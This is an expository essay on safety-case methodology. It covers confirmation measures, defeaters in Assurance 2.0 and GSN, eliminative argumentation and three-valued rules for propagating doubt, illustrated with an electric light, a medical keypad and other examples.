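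Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give a more realistic example. Engineers have checked a test oracle extensively, but only against the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed slightly. The check provides no information about how the oracle handles the changed requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, without further information, the confirmation measure is zero and the evidence has no value. This seems too harsh. The check might well have revealed a fault in the unchanged part of the oracle, so passing it should provide some support. It would make more sense to split the claim, use the old evidence to support the part about unchanged requirements, and look for new evidence on the rest.

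Keynes's measure has a ceiling that falls as prior confidence in the claim rises. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an expert who moves from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9). Keynes's measure is then 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". But confidence cannot exceed 1, so even conclusive proof scores at most 0.30 for an expert who starts at 0.5, and 0.05 for one who starts at 0.9. A fixed threshold for this measure could therefore reject excellent evidence just because people already believed the claim. Good's measure has no such ceiling and gives the move from 0.5 to 0.9 a score of 0.95.

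Using both measures has some benefit. Keynes's measure also equals log [P(E|C) / P(E)], so an assessor can calculate it from two different pairs of estimates. If the results differ, the estimates are inconsistent. Good's measure requires the assessor to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also says there is value in asking experts to consider several measures.

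The same reasoning helps a team choose its next piece of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second result adds most when it would be surprising given the first result alone, but expected if the claim is also true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the wiring has passed the sensitive test and confidence that it is sound is 90.5%. Repeating the test adds little, because a test that missed a fault once will probably miss it again. If sound wiring has a 99% chance of passing the repeat and faulty wiring has a 90% chance, confidence rises only to 91.3%. A different kind of inspection, which 95% of sound wiring and 10% of faulty wiring would pass regardless of the first result, would raise it to 98.9%.

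### Evidence against the claim

If a result is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true, it is counter-evidence, and Good's measure is negative. A reading that appears in 10% of sound installations and 95% of faulty ones scores −0.98. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish counter-evidence, which gives people a reason to think the claim is false, from evidence that is only insufficient or not quite relevant.

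People building a case for a system may not look for such evidence, so the measures are partly meant to guard against bias. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) proposes a measure that treats the claim and its negation symmetrically, so its users must also consider whether the evidence could disprove the claim.

Counter-evidence can look like support. Bloomfield and Rushby repeat Good's example about the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and get a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, where the claim is false, so Good's measure is about −1. Similarly, when a team presents a long list of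 faults it has found and fixed, the length of the list may be a sign that many more remain, even though each repair improves the software.

Since an evidence node makes no claim, the same report can support one claim and count against another. In Version 3 of SCSC's GSN standard, an author can show that a solution contradicts a goal by drawing a dashed arrow, called Challenges, from the solution to the goal. If the counter-evidence is valid, the goal is marked with a cross. In Assurance 2.0, counter-evidence belongs to a defeater, and Bloomfield and colleagues have separate rules for how a contradicted claim affects the rest of the case.

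### Can assessors estimate these probabilities?

Bloomfield and Rushby expect some readers to doubt that engineers can make such estimates, and they discuss well-known experiments that seem to justify the doubt. In one, people are told that 1% of a population has a disease, and that a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. They are then asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. The correct answer is about 9%, but their answers average 85%.

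In another experiment, people read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people are naturally good at weighing evidence, and that even when asked for a probability, they judge how strongly the evidence supports the claim. A positive test is strong evidence of the disease, with a score of 1 on Good's measure. The description of Linda supports the feminist part of the longer statement but adds no support for the shorter one. On this view, confirmation measures suit human assessors better than plain probabilities do.

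The reply is plausible as psychology, but it creates a problem for their own method. In the 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures to decide whether evidence is good enough, then ask assessors for P(C|E) to calculate confidence. If people tend to report the strength of the evidence when asked for a probability, these answers may be much too high, as in the disease example. Natural judgement also misleads people about Linda. Bloomfield and Rushby say that an assurance case should not accept the longer statement, because nothing in the evidence shows that she is a bank teller.

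Bloomfield and Rushby's other answer is more convincing. They require only that the written justification consider how far the evidence raises belief in the claim or distinguishes it from alternatives, which can be done without numbers. An assessor who cannot choose between 0.10 and 0.20 can still ask whether faulty wiring would probably have passed the test. For assessors who want to use numbers, Bloomfield and Rushby offer a verbal scale from "certain" to "very surprised", with a representative number for each level. They also recommend trying different numbers to see how much the result depends on them.

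People can interpret verbal estimates differently. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting challenges to a case, repeats a warning from earlier research that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. An author could easily do this with Good's measure. Lowering the estimated chance that faulty wiring passes from 10% to 2% raises the score from 0.98 to 1.68 without any more tests, so a reviewer should ask where the 2% came from.

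## Defeaters: recording a challenge to the case

If a reviewer distrusts an estimate such as that 2% but objects only in a meeting, people who read the case later will probably never learn of the objection. In Assurance 2.0 the reviewer can record it as a defeater, a node containing a claim against some part of the case. The claim may be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" or as definite as "this certificate is for a different building". A doubt is a defeater that nobody has investigated yet, so it has no subcase beneath it. Bloomfield and colleagues draw all defeaters, including doubts, as red ovals and ordinary claims as blue ones.

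Defeaters are meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that one is right. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with the Nimrod aircraft. Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that everyone involved assumed it was "safe anyway", because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case became mostly paperwork. Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards. Just as engineers have to search a system for hazards, they should search a case for defeaters instead of waiting for a reviewer to find them.

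### Three ways to attack an argument

The philosopher John Pollock used the word "defeater" for information that can force someone to withdraw the conclusion of an argument. A rebutting defeater attacks the conclusion itself. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference, giving a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from the premises but not showing that the conclusion is false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, also use undermining defeaters, which attack a premise. They brought them into assurance cases but credit them to Henry Prakken, who studies argumentation.

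They adapt an example from Toulmin in which Harry is said to be a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. A rebutting defeater would be that Harry has renounced his citizenship, which makes the conclusion false. An undercutting defeater would be that both his parents were foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda, so birth there does not make him British, though he may have become a citizen in some other way. An undermining defeater would be that he was born in London, which makes the premise false, though he could still be British.

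Each kind has a natural target in the case for the electric light:

| Kind | What the defeater claims | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The light stays dark when someone presses the switch | The top claim, "The light is OK" |
| Undercutting | The light also depends on a circuit breaker | The argument node, or the sideclaim that only the bulb, the switch and the wiring need considering |
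| Undermining | The test certificate is for the flat upstairs | The evidence node beneath "The wiring is OK" |

Only the dark light shows that the top claim is false. The breaker and the untested wiring may both be fine. Each challenge therefore needs a different remedy: repairing the light, adding a subclaim about the breaker, or obtaining the right certificate for the wiring.

Whether a defeater rebuts or undercuts depends partly on how the author has drawn the case. The claim about the circuit breaker undercuts the step to the top claim, but it also rebuts the sideclaim because it directly contradicts it.

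Engineers also use Pollock's terms inconsistently. Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercut" when the evidence is too weak for its claim, for example because the team ran too few tests. SCSC's guidance on challenges uses "rebut" when the challenge is a goal with an argument beneath it and "undercut" when it is a piece of evidence. Under that guidance, a photograph of the dark light would undercut "The light is OK", although Pollock would have said it rebuts the claim. SCSC acknowledges that another part of its standard uses the words differently and plans to resolve this in the next version.

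### A special node or a special arrow

In Assurance 2.0, a defeater may point to a claim, an argument node, an evidence node, a subcase node or another defeater. It needs no argument node between it and its target, because Bloomfield and colleagues regard it as more a critique of the argument than a part of it. They recommend placing it beside its target, with its own subcase below. The software treats every defeater as damaging to its target if true, so someone has to judge whether it would be.

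Version 3 of GSN records a challenge with a dashed Challenges arrow rather than a special node. The arrow can start from an ordinary goal or a solution and can point at any node or arrow, including another Challenges arrow. A cross on any of these targets marks it as defeated.

| | Assurance 2.0 | GSN version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What identifies a challenge | A red oval | A dashed arrow |
| What can make the challenge | A claim | A goal or a solution |
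| What it can be aimed at | Any node | Any node or arrow |

GSN lets a reviewer challenge a goal directly with a piece of evidence, which is quick but can be obscure. A solution labelled "Photograph of fuse box" contains no claim, so the reader has to work out how the photograph relates to the light. SCSC asks authors to make the point of a challenge unmistakable, which is hard to do in a noun phrase, so an objection that needs explaining should probably be a goal.

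Challenging an arrow is useful when the evidence is accurate but does not support the claim, as when an author cites the upstairs certificate for all the wiring in the house. SCSC warns that a reviewer can easily put the challenge on the evidence when the fault is in how the author uses it. In GSN the challenge should go on the arrow between the goal and the certificate, and in Assurance 2.0 it would go on the argument node between them.

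Where a GSN goal has several subgoals, their arrows form one indivisible inference, and a challenge aimed at the arrow to "The bulb is OK" would look like an objection about the bulb. This is why a reviewer who doubts that the subgoals suffice has to insert a strategy first:

```
 NOWHERE TO AIM                 WITH A STRATEGY INSERTED

   Light is OK                  Light is OK
    /   |   \                       |
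   v    v    v                      v
 Bulb Switch Wiring             Strategy: argue    [X] <- - -  Goal: the light
  OK    OK    OK                over the parts                 also depends on a
                                 /   |   \                     circuit breaker
                                v    v    v
                              Bulb Switch Wiring
                               OK    OK    OK
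```

If there is only one subgoal, the reviewer can either challenge the arrow or add a strategy. SCSC notes that it is often better to challenge an argument as its author wrote it.

The inserted strategy is hard to reconcile with SCSC's principle that authors should be able to delete every strategy without changing the logic. If a strategy has a cross on it, deleting the strategy also removes the only sign that the inference has failed.

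The meaning of the cross also depends on the team's process. In SCSC's worked example, drawing a challenge defeats its target at once, and the target recovers only if someone defeats the challenge. But SCSC also allows a process in which a new challenge only raises a doubt for someone to resolve. Readers therefore need to know whether a cross means somebody has objected or that the team has accepted the objection.

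### How a defeater ends

Bloomfield and colleagues follow one defeater through the case for the electric light. They point it at the sideclaim to assert that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are not the only things to consider, since each part may be OK now but fail soon afterwards. The original case never defined "OK", so it has no requirement for how long the light must work.

The developers can try to refute the defeater, often by attacking a claim in its subcase. To the claim that the bulb is OK now but wears out, they reply that the bulb has a long life because it is an LED. (For an older type of bulb, they could cite a label promising 10,000 hours.) This answers the claim about the bulb, but the switch and the wiring could still fail, so the defeater remains unresolved.

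A reply to a defeater has to add something new. If a reviewer objects that the light is not OK, a second defeater stating that this is false only repeats the original claim. Once the developers have refuted a defeater, it no longer affects the case, but they can keep it and its subcase as commentary so that someone who later has the same worry about the bulb can find the answer.

In this example the objection is justified, so Bloomfield and colleagues change the argument. A new concretion defines "OK" to mean that the light works now and should continue to work for a stated time under a stated pattern of use. The argument splits into one branch about the present and another about the future, and an adjusted version of the defeater's subcase supports the second. In ordinary practice they would have skipped the investigation of bulbs, sustained the defeater at once by assuming that the light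 could fail in the near future, and then revised the case.

The author can mark the old defeater as "addressed", which turns it into a comment. The comment needs a note explaining the original problem, because the defeater no longer fits the revised diagram. Sometimes the system has to change as well. If the investigation had shown that the bulb would burn out within a week, improving the definition of "OK" would not have kept the hallway lit. For a more complex system, engineers might add a monitor that detects the dangerous condition during operation and masks it.

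The last option is to accept the defeater as a residual risk. For example, the owner may decide to tolerate the possibility that the switch could one day fail and leave the hallway dark for an evening. Bloomfield and colleagues require a written justification that considers how likely the problem is and how much harm it would do. A justification adequate for a hallway would not be adequate for an operating theatre with the same switch.

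GSN has no separate symbol for a doubt that people have accepted. SCSC says only that defeaters left in a finished diagram may represent accepted doubts, so the reader needs accompanying text to distinguish them from forgotten ones.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a case is not complete until the team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. This rule is sensible, but it gives a team with a deadline a reason to dismiss defeaters too easily. *Defeater Cards* therefore recommends recording why the team dismissed each one and the assumptions behind the dismissal. For the bulb, one assumption might be that the fitting lets heat escape. If someone later installs an enclosed fitting, a reviewer can see that the question about the bulb's life is open again.

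### Exploratory and exact defeaters

The defeater about future failure is exploratory, meaning it challenges a node without being its exact negation. Refuting an exploratory defeater removes an objection, but the node still needs its own support.

An exact defeater negates its target, so refuting the defeater establishes the target. Bloomfield and colleagues allow an exact defeater to point only at a claim or another defeater. The target should have no subcase of its own, and their software ignores any subcase it does have. An exact defeater is thus a step in the main argument, whereas an exploratory one is a commentary on it. A separate set of rules determines how each kind changes the assessment of other claims.

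The software does not determine whether one English sentence negates another, so the author has to declare it and can easily get it wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues use "Bulb has long life" as an exact defeater of "Bulb is OK now but wears out". Neither sentence negates the other, because both are false if the bulb is already dead. The step works only if something else in the case establishes that the bulb is OK now. Bloomfield and colleagues do say that the justification should explain why one claim negates the other, and that the author may have to refine the wording.

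GSN does not formally distinguish the two kinds, although authors can get the same effects informally.

### Arguing by elimination

An author can build a whole case around an exact defeater. In eliminative argumentation, the author starts from the claim that the system is unsafe, lists the reasons why that could be true, and refutes them one by one. For the electric light, the argument looks like this:

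```
                   The light is OK
                          ^
                          |
                   EXACT DEFEATER
                The light is not OK
                          ^
                          |
            Any one of these would be enough
              ^           ^            ^
              |           |            |
           Bulb is     Switch is    Wiring is
           faulty      faulty       faulty
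```

A single faulty part would be enough to show that the light is not OK, so the author has to refute all three subclaims.

The idea goes back to Francis Bacon. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) describes the method Bacon proposed in 1620 for finding the causes of natural phenomena. To study heat, a scientist compiles three tables. The first lists cases where heat is present, such as the sun's rays, the second lists similar cases where it is absent, and the third lists cases where its degree varies. The scientist then looks for a property that is always present with heat, always absent without it, and increases and decreases with it. One counterexample is enough to reject a candidate. Bacon had little respect for scientists who only collected examples that agreed with their conclusion.

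Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, adapted this approach to assurance cases. In their method, a successful test increases confidence only when people know which reason for doubt it eliminated.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, apply the method to the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and logs of the device in use show no user errors. An ordinary case might end there, but Goodenough and colleagues go on to ask what could be wrong with each piece of evidence:

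| Evidence | Remaining reason for doubt | Eliminated? |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | The experts reviewed an old design | Yes |
| Design review | The review process was deficient | Yes |
| Logs | The logs were inaccurate | Yes |
| Logs | There were too few trials | Yes |
| Logs | The users were not typical | No |
| Logs | The conditions of use were not typical | No |

This example demonstrates the method well, because people who are satisfied with error-free logs can easily miss the last two doubts.

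BlackBerry QNX adopted the approach and encourages the engineer who prepares a case to record every doubt about the system's safety. The company hopes to use confirmation bias to its advantage, because someone who sets out to show that a system is unsafe will tend to notice evidence of danger. The effect presumably depends on the engineer's incentives, since an engineer whose bonus is tied to shipping the product may argue only weakly that it is unsafe.

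In 2020, Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce reported on their experience using eliminative argumentation as practitioners, which Bloomfield and colleagues cite as a successful use of the method on real systems. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (Millet, Diemert and colleagues, 2023) presents a larger public example that both men worked on, a case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, from damage. The case has 509 nodes, took about three months to create, and went through validation with CERN experts. Eliminative argumentation is therefore practical for cases of that size. To learn whether it finds problems that a positive argument would miss, separate teams would need to assess the same system, each using one of the two methods.

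The method has also become less strict in practice. In the original version, an author could not support a claim directly with subclaims. Diemert and colleagues allow it because a complex claim is easier to argue in pieces.

### Has anyone thought of every reason?

Refuting three reasons why the light could be faulty does not help if the real reason is a fourth. The eliminative argument relies on the same premise as the positive one, as a comparison of the two rules shows (taking "faulty" to mean "not OK"):

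```
POSITIVE      If the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK,
              then the light is OK.

ELIMINATIVE   If the light is not OK,
              then the bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty.
```

Each rule is false only when all three parts are OK and the light is not. The rules are therefore logically equivalent, and a tripped circuit breaker makes both false. Any advantage of the eliminative version must be psychological. People may find it easier to imagine how a light could fail than to notice a gap in a list of working parts.

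Diemert and colleagues concede that listing doubts only replaces the question of whether the subclaims are sufficient with the question "Have all doubts been identified?" They suggest arguing that the list is complete, much as one would for a hazard list, by citing the experience of the people involved and their systematic method. Some doubt will remain, and the case's author should report it as a risk.

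Goodenough and colleagues are more pessimistic about completeness. They think nobody will identify every defeater, just as nobody can be sure of having identified every hazard, because people may use a system in ways its designers never imagined. They recommend finding as many as is reasonable and practicable. In their later paper, they add that every safety case is open to revision when new information appears, and that their method only makes this visible. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the problem is peculiar to eliminative argumentation, but it does not help a regulator decide whether a particular list of defeaters is long enough.

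Checklists can help somewhat. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters for computer-controlled physical systems into seven broad categories, one of which is logical fallacies. A team that has found no defeaters in a category has a reason to look again, and software that proposes defeaters can prompt people in a similar way. But the taxonomy is meant to grow as people find new defeaters. To decide when to stop looking, SCSC recommends completing a systematic process and applying expert judgement, which is the hardest part.

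### What a count of defeaters measures

In the keypad example, the developers have eliminated four of six doubts. Goodenough and colleagues write this as 4|6, read "four out of six", and call it a Baconian probability. Unlike an ordinary probability of zero, a score of 0|6 would mean that no doubts had been eliminated, not that the claim was false. A score of 2|4 also differs from 1|2, even though the fractions are equal, because more doubts have been identified and more remain.

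Graydon objects that defeaters are not equally important. Suppose a team cites software test results, and reviewers raise two doubts. The testers may have tested the wrong version, or random memory errors may have corrupted the test report while someone was typing it. The score is 1|2 whichever doubt the team eliminates, although the first is a serious possibility and the second is almost absurd.

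The count also depends on how people divide up their doubts. Goodenough and colleagues describe a program with four blocks of code, where the aim is to rule out errors so gross that any run of the affected block would reveal them. One successful test has run blocks 1, 2 and 4. From this same evidence, an analyst acting in good faith could report three of four doubts eliminated by counting blocks, or one of two by counting paths through the program.

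Goodenough and colleagues reply that the important figure is the number of doubts that remain, which is one under either method. Adding easily refuted doubts doesn't change this figure, which matters because *Defeater Cards* warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters. If someone added ten silly doubts about the keypad and refuted them all, the score would rise from 4|6 to 14|16, but two doubts would still remain. However, the reply is only a partial answer, because the number of remaining doubts can also depend on how people divide them. If the untested path in the program contained three blocks instead of one, an analyst counting paths would report one remaining doubt and an analyst counting blocks would report three.

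The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who developed the idea of Baconian probability, had avoided these problems by ranking tests instead of counting them. In his example, an experimenter tested whether bees can distinguish colours by teaching them to find food on a blue card, then varying other things that might have guided them, such as shape and smell. Cohen put such tests in order, starting with the factor most likely to expose a false hypothesis, and each test also varied all the earlier factors. A hypothesis that passes the fourth test has therefore also passed the third, and it has better support than one that failed at the fourth. The ranks do not show how much better, and they cannot be compared between different kinds of hypothesis.

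Goodenough and colleagues dropped the ordering, so Graydon recommends that they also drop the name. Graydon accepts that a simple count might still be useful if most defeaters turn out to be similarly important, but in 2016 knew of no study that had tested this.

Diemert and colleagues, who include Goodenough and Weinstock, now use levels of confidence (unknown, low, moderate and high), and the case's author writes a rule for reaching each level. In an example about a sorting routine, code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that the routine has no defects, and adding a formal proof raises it to high. A reviewer can dispute such a rule, for example by asking whether the unit tests were thorough enough. Diemert and colleagues are still working on how to combine levels across a case. The list of remaining doubts is more useful than either kind of score for deciding what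 to do next. For example, a manufacturer who reads that the users in the keypad trial were not typical knows to recruit more typical users for the next one.

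## How a challenge changes the assessment of the case

The keypad's manufacturer also needs to know which other claims are in question until the new trial is complete. In Assurance 2.0, software can work this out by giving every claim one of three values. A claim is true if its support is complete, false if the case refutes it, and unsupported otherwise. Bloomfield and colleagues use these values to find the parts of a case still open to challenge. They do not try to decide who is right about a disputed claim, because they expect the developers to settle every dispute before finishing the case.

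The software treats each written justification as good, without evaluating it, until someone challenges it with a defeater. A complete case that nobody has reviewed can therefore be assessed as true from top to bottom. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer defeaters to a box for reviewers to tick because defeaters record why a reviewer disagrees.

The table sets out their rules.

| Item | Condition | Value |
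|---|---|---|
| Assumption | None | True |
| Claim with nothing beneath it | None | Unsupported |
| Claim supported by a subcase kept elsewhere | The subcase has a value for its top claim | The same value |
| | It has none | Unsupported |
| Measured claim | The evidence is present | True |
| | The evidence is missing | Unsupported |
| Useful claim, if its measured claim and any sideclaim are true | The evidence strongly favours it | True |
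| | The evidence is neutral | Unsupported |
| | The evidence strongly contradicts it | False |
| Parent claim of an ordinary step | All subclaims and any sideclaim are true | True |
| | Anything else | Unsupported |
| Claim challenged by an exploratory defeater | The defeater is false | As if the defeater were absent |
| | The defeater is true or unsupported | Unsupported |
| Claim challenged by an exact defeater | The defeater is false | True |
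| | The defeater is true | False |
| | The defeater is unsupported | Unsupported |

Software can apply one of the two rules for evidence, but a person has to apply the other. Suppose a test report shows that a program failed 3 of 1,000 tests. The measured claim, "the program failed 3 of 1,000 tests", is true because the report exists. The useful claim, "the program meets its requirements", is false, but a person has to decide that the evidence contradicts it, perhaps using a confirmation measure.

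A defeater that points at an argument node or an evidence node affects the claim directly above that node and overrides any support the claim has from elsewhere. A defeater that people have accepted as a residual risk counts as false, which means only that it no longer blocks the case. They may still think it could well be true.

### Why "false" does not pass upwards

An ordinary argument step asserts that the parent claim is true if the subclaims and the sideclaim are. It asserts nothing about what follows if one of them is false. The example of unreachable code shows the difference:

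```
RULE         If the tests ran all the code, none of it is unreachable.
FINDING      The tests did not run all the code.

INVALID      Some of the code is unreachable.
VALID        The case has not shown whether any code is unreachable.
```

A false subclaim makes its parent claim unsupported, not false. For example, a subclaim about testing may be false only because the testers left out a test. Concluding from this that the parent claim is false would be an invalid inference, which logicians call "denying the antecedent", the antecedent being the "if" part of the rule.

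The rule seems too cautious for the electric light, which needs all its parts, so a dead bulb does mean that the light is not OK. The subclaims here are necessary as well as sufficient, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that "false" could legitimately pass upwards in such a situation. Their software cannot detect these situations because it does not interpret the text in the nodes, so they advise the author to use an exact defeater instead. For the light, this would be "The light is not OK", supported by the dead bulb, and it would make the top claim false.

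A sustained exploratory defeater also leaves its target unsupported, because the defeater may be true without the target being false. Even if the light depends on a circuit breaker, the breaker may be closed and the light may work. An uninvestigated doubt has the same effect on the target, so a reader has to look at the defeater to see what to do next. If the defeater is true, the developers have to revise the argument and perhaps the system. If it is unsupported, someone has to investigate it.

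Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), a group of DNV engineers and academics, propose a different rule in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*. Under their rule, "false" passes upwards whenever the sideclaim is true. They call the third value "uncertain".

| Sideclaim | Subclaims taken together | Parent claim, Bloomfield and colleagues | Parent claim, Hafver and colleagues |
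|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | Unsupported | False |
| True | Unsupported or uncertain | Unsupported | Uncertain |
| False, unsupported or uncertain | Any value | Unsupported | Uncertain |

One example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. The subclaim is that it finds as many cracks as experts do in the same set of test images, and the sideclaim is that experts working from images are representative of experts on site. If the sideclaim is true and the tool does worse than the experts on the images, it is reasonable to conclude that the top claim is false.

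However, the same rule gives the invalid conclusion above when applied to unreachable code. It works only if the sideclaim establishes that the subclaims and the parent claim are true or false together. Most sideclaims in Assurance 2.0 don't have to establish that much. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real cases. The 2024 rule is safer for an author who has not checked for this equivalence, but it gives less information about a case in which something has clearly failed.

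### When subclaims may be joined by "or"

The subclaims of a step normally all have to be true. A system with two redundant parts, A and B, looks like an exception because either part is enough to keep it safe, so an author might want to join a subclaim about A and one about B with "or".

Bloomfield and colleagues explain why this would be a mistake. With "or", the author could finish the argument by considering only the situation in which A works, although nobody knows in advance which part will fail. The author would also overlook the possibility that A and B interfere with each other when both are working. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore join three subclaims with "and", one for each combination in which at least one part works. Their wording only describes which parts are working, so read literally, no two of the subclaims can be true at once. They make sense as three claims about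 safety:

- the system is safe when both parts work;
- the system is safe when only A works;
- the system is safe when only B works.

A sideclaim would also have to rule out the situation in which neither works.

In a negative argument, the aim is to examine whether the system is unsafe, and here "or" is appropriate. De Morgan's law, a basic rule of logic, states that denying several claims joined by "and" is the same as joining their denials with "or":

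```
NOT (safe with both  AND  safe with A only  AND  safe with B only)

  =  unsafe with both  OR  unsafe with A only  OR  unsafe with B only
```

One dangerous situation is enough to make the system unsafe, so the parent claim of an "or" step is true if the sideclaim and at least one subclaim are true. Otherwise, the parent claim is unsupported.

De Morgan's law only rewrites the subclaims. The author still has to justify the step from "unsafe in one of these situations" to "the system is unsafe", because inferring the negative rule from the positive one is another case of denying the antecedent. Bloomfield and colleagues point this out in a footnote. The step is easy to justify for A and B, but it might not be for the unreachable code.

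Software could choose between "and" and "or" automatically by counting the defeaters above a step, since an odd number means the argument is negative. Bloomfield and colleagues instead require the case's author to choose, so that assessors can see that a person made the decision.

"Claims, Arguments and Evidence" identifies only one use for "or" in a positive argument, in a template that covers several versions of a system. A template for a light might allow either an LED or an older bulb with a label promising 10,000 hours, and the case author completes whichever branch applies. The paper rejects using "or" to hold a second argument in reserve in case assessors dislike the first, because the case author could then leave the second unfinished. Using "and" also has a drawback, because a flaw in the reserve argument leaves the parent claim unsupported even if the first argument is good.

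### The electric light, from the evidence upwards

Bloomfield and colleagues apply all these rules to the light. As before, a defeater challenges the sideclaim that only the bulb, the switch and the wiring need considering, on the grounds that parts which are OK now may soon fail. The developers reply that the bulb is an LED. The drawing gives the value of each claim:

```
The light is OK                                        UNSUPPORTED
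 |
 |-- The bulb is OK                                    TRUE
 |-- The switch is OK                                  TRUE
 |-- The wiring is OK                                  TRUE
 |
 |-- SIDECLAIM: only these three need considering      UNSUPPORTED
      ^
      :  exploratory defeater
      :
     These three cases are not enough                  UNSUPPORTED
      |
      |   (joined by "or")
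      |-- The switch is OK now but may soon fail       UNSUPPORTED
      |-- The wiring is OK now but may soon fail       UNSUPPORTED
      |-- The bulb is OK now but wears out             FALSE
           ^
           :  exact defeater
           :
          The bulb has a long life                     TRUE
           |
           |   (joined by "or")
           |-- The label promises 10,000 hours         UNSUPPORTED
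           |-- The bulb is an LED                      TRUE
                |
               Evidence about the bulb                 present
```

At the bottom of the case, the evidence is present, so the claim that the bulb is an LED is true. Nobody has provided a label, but the lower "or" step needs only one true subclaim, so "The bulb has a long life" is also true. That claim is an exact defeater of "The bulb is OK now but wears out", which is therefore false.

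The upper "or" step now has one false subclaim and two unsupported ones, so the exploratory defeater is unsupported. The defeater still overrides the separate subcase that had made the sideclaim true, so the sideclaim becomes unsupported. The top claim then becomes unsupported too, even though all three of its subclaims are true.

This result makes sense because the developers have answered the objection about the bulb but not the ones about the switch and the wiring, so they do not yet know whether the light will keep working.

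### Can an eliminative argument close?

Suppose the developers go on to show that the switch and the wiring will last as well. All three reasons behind the exploratory defeater are now false. The defeater still remains unsupported instead of becoming false, because the parent claim of an "or" step is unsupported whenever none of its subclaims is true. The top claim therefore remains unsupported too, instead of becoming true again, even though the developers have answered every objection.

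The same thing happens when the whole case is an eliminative argument, with "The light is not OK" as an exact defeater of the top claim:

| Claim | Value under the published rules | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The bulb is faulty | False | False |
| The switch is faulty | False | False |
| The wiring is faulty | False | False |
| The light is not OK | Unsupported | False |
| The light is OK | Unsupported | True |

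The "or" step runs in the wrong direction. Under this step, if any part is faulty, the light is not OK. Ruling out a faulty light requires the converse, that if the light is not OK, one of these parts must be faulty. The converse depends on the list of faults being complete, and the published rules provide no way to use that information.

An author has few ways around the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby state that only contradicting evidence or an exact defeater can make a claim false. Switching the light on and seeing it shine would contradict "The light is not OK", but then the list of faults would contribute nothing. An exact defeater of "The light is not OK" would just be "The light is OK" again, and the software would ignore the list of faults beneath the defeated claim. Marking a defeater as "addressed" turns it into a comment. This works for the exploratory defeater about future failure,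 but not for the exact defeater "The light is not OK", because it is the top claim's only support.

A workable alternative is to split the positive claim first. The author divides "The light is OK" into claims about the bulb, the switch and the wiring, and gives each its own exact defeater, such as "The bulb is faulty". If evidence contradicts all three defeaters, the three positive claims become true, and an ordinary "and" step makes the top claim true. Eliminative arguments can therefore close under the published rules, but not through an "or" step.

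Bloomfield and colleagues present the eliminative argument as a way to provide assurance that the light is OK, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe dividing "the system is unsafe" into possible reasons until evidence can refute each one. Neither account has a rule for carrying those refutations up to the parent claim, which looks like an oversight. A suitable rule would make the parent claim false if every subclaim is false and a sideclaim establishes that the list of reasons is complete. Hafver and colleagues' rule already gives this result.

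No correction seems to have followed. In their October 2024 summary, Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend "or" steps for refuting claims. In the August 2025 revision of their paper on confidence, they repeated that "false" cannot in general pass upwards and referred readers to the 2024 report for details of "or" steps. The web page where Bloomfield and colleagues publish that report lists no erratum or new edition.

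### What one doubt does to the top claim

A reviewer can make the top claim of a finished case unsupported by adding one red oval that reads "I think there is something wrong here". The doubt spreads from its target to each claim above it, up to the top. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds that any probabilities attached to these claims become meaningless, though probabilities elsewhere in the case may remain usable.

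This makes it hard for a team to overlook an objection. But the top claim has the same value whether someone has a vague worry about a label or has proved that the system has a dangerous fault, and whether one doubt remains or fifty. A new doubt about a system already in service does not necessarily justify switching it off, and the three values cannot help with that decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* therefore recommends a process for investigating threats discovered after deployment, starting with the most significant.

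Hafver and colleagues defend the strict approach. Under their rules, too, an uncertain claim leaves the top claim uncertain, and they argue that nobody should accept an argument while uncertainties remain. They consider turning their rule into a formula for probabilities, which would help identify the uncertainties that matter most, but warn that the numbers would look more precise than people's knowledge justifies.

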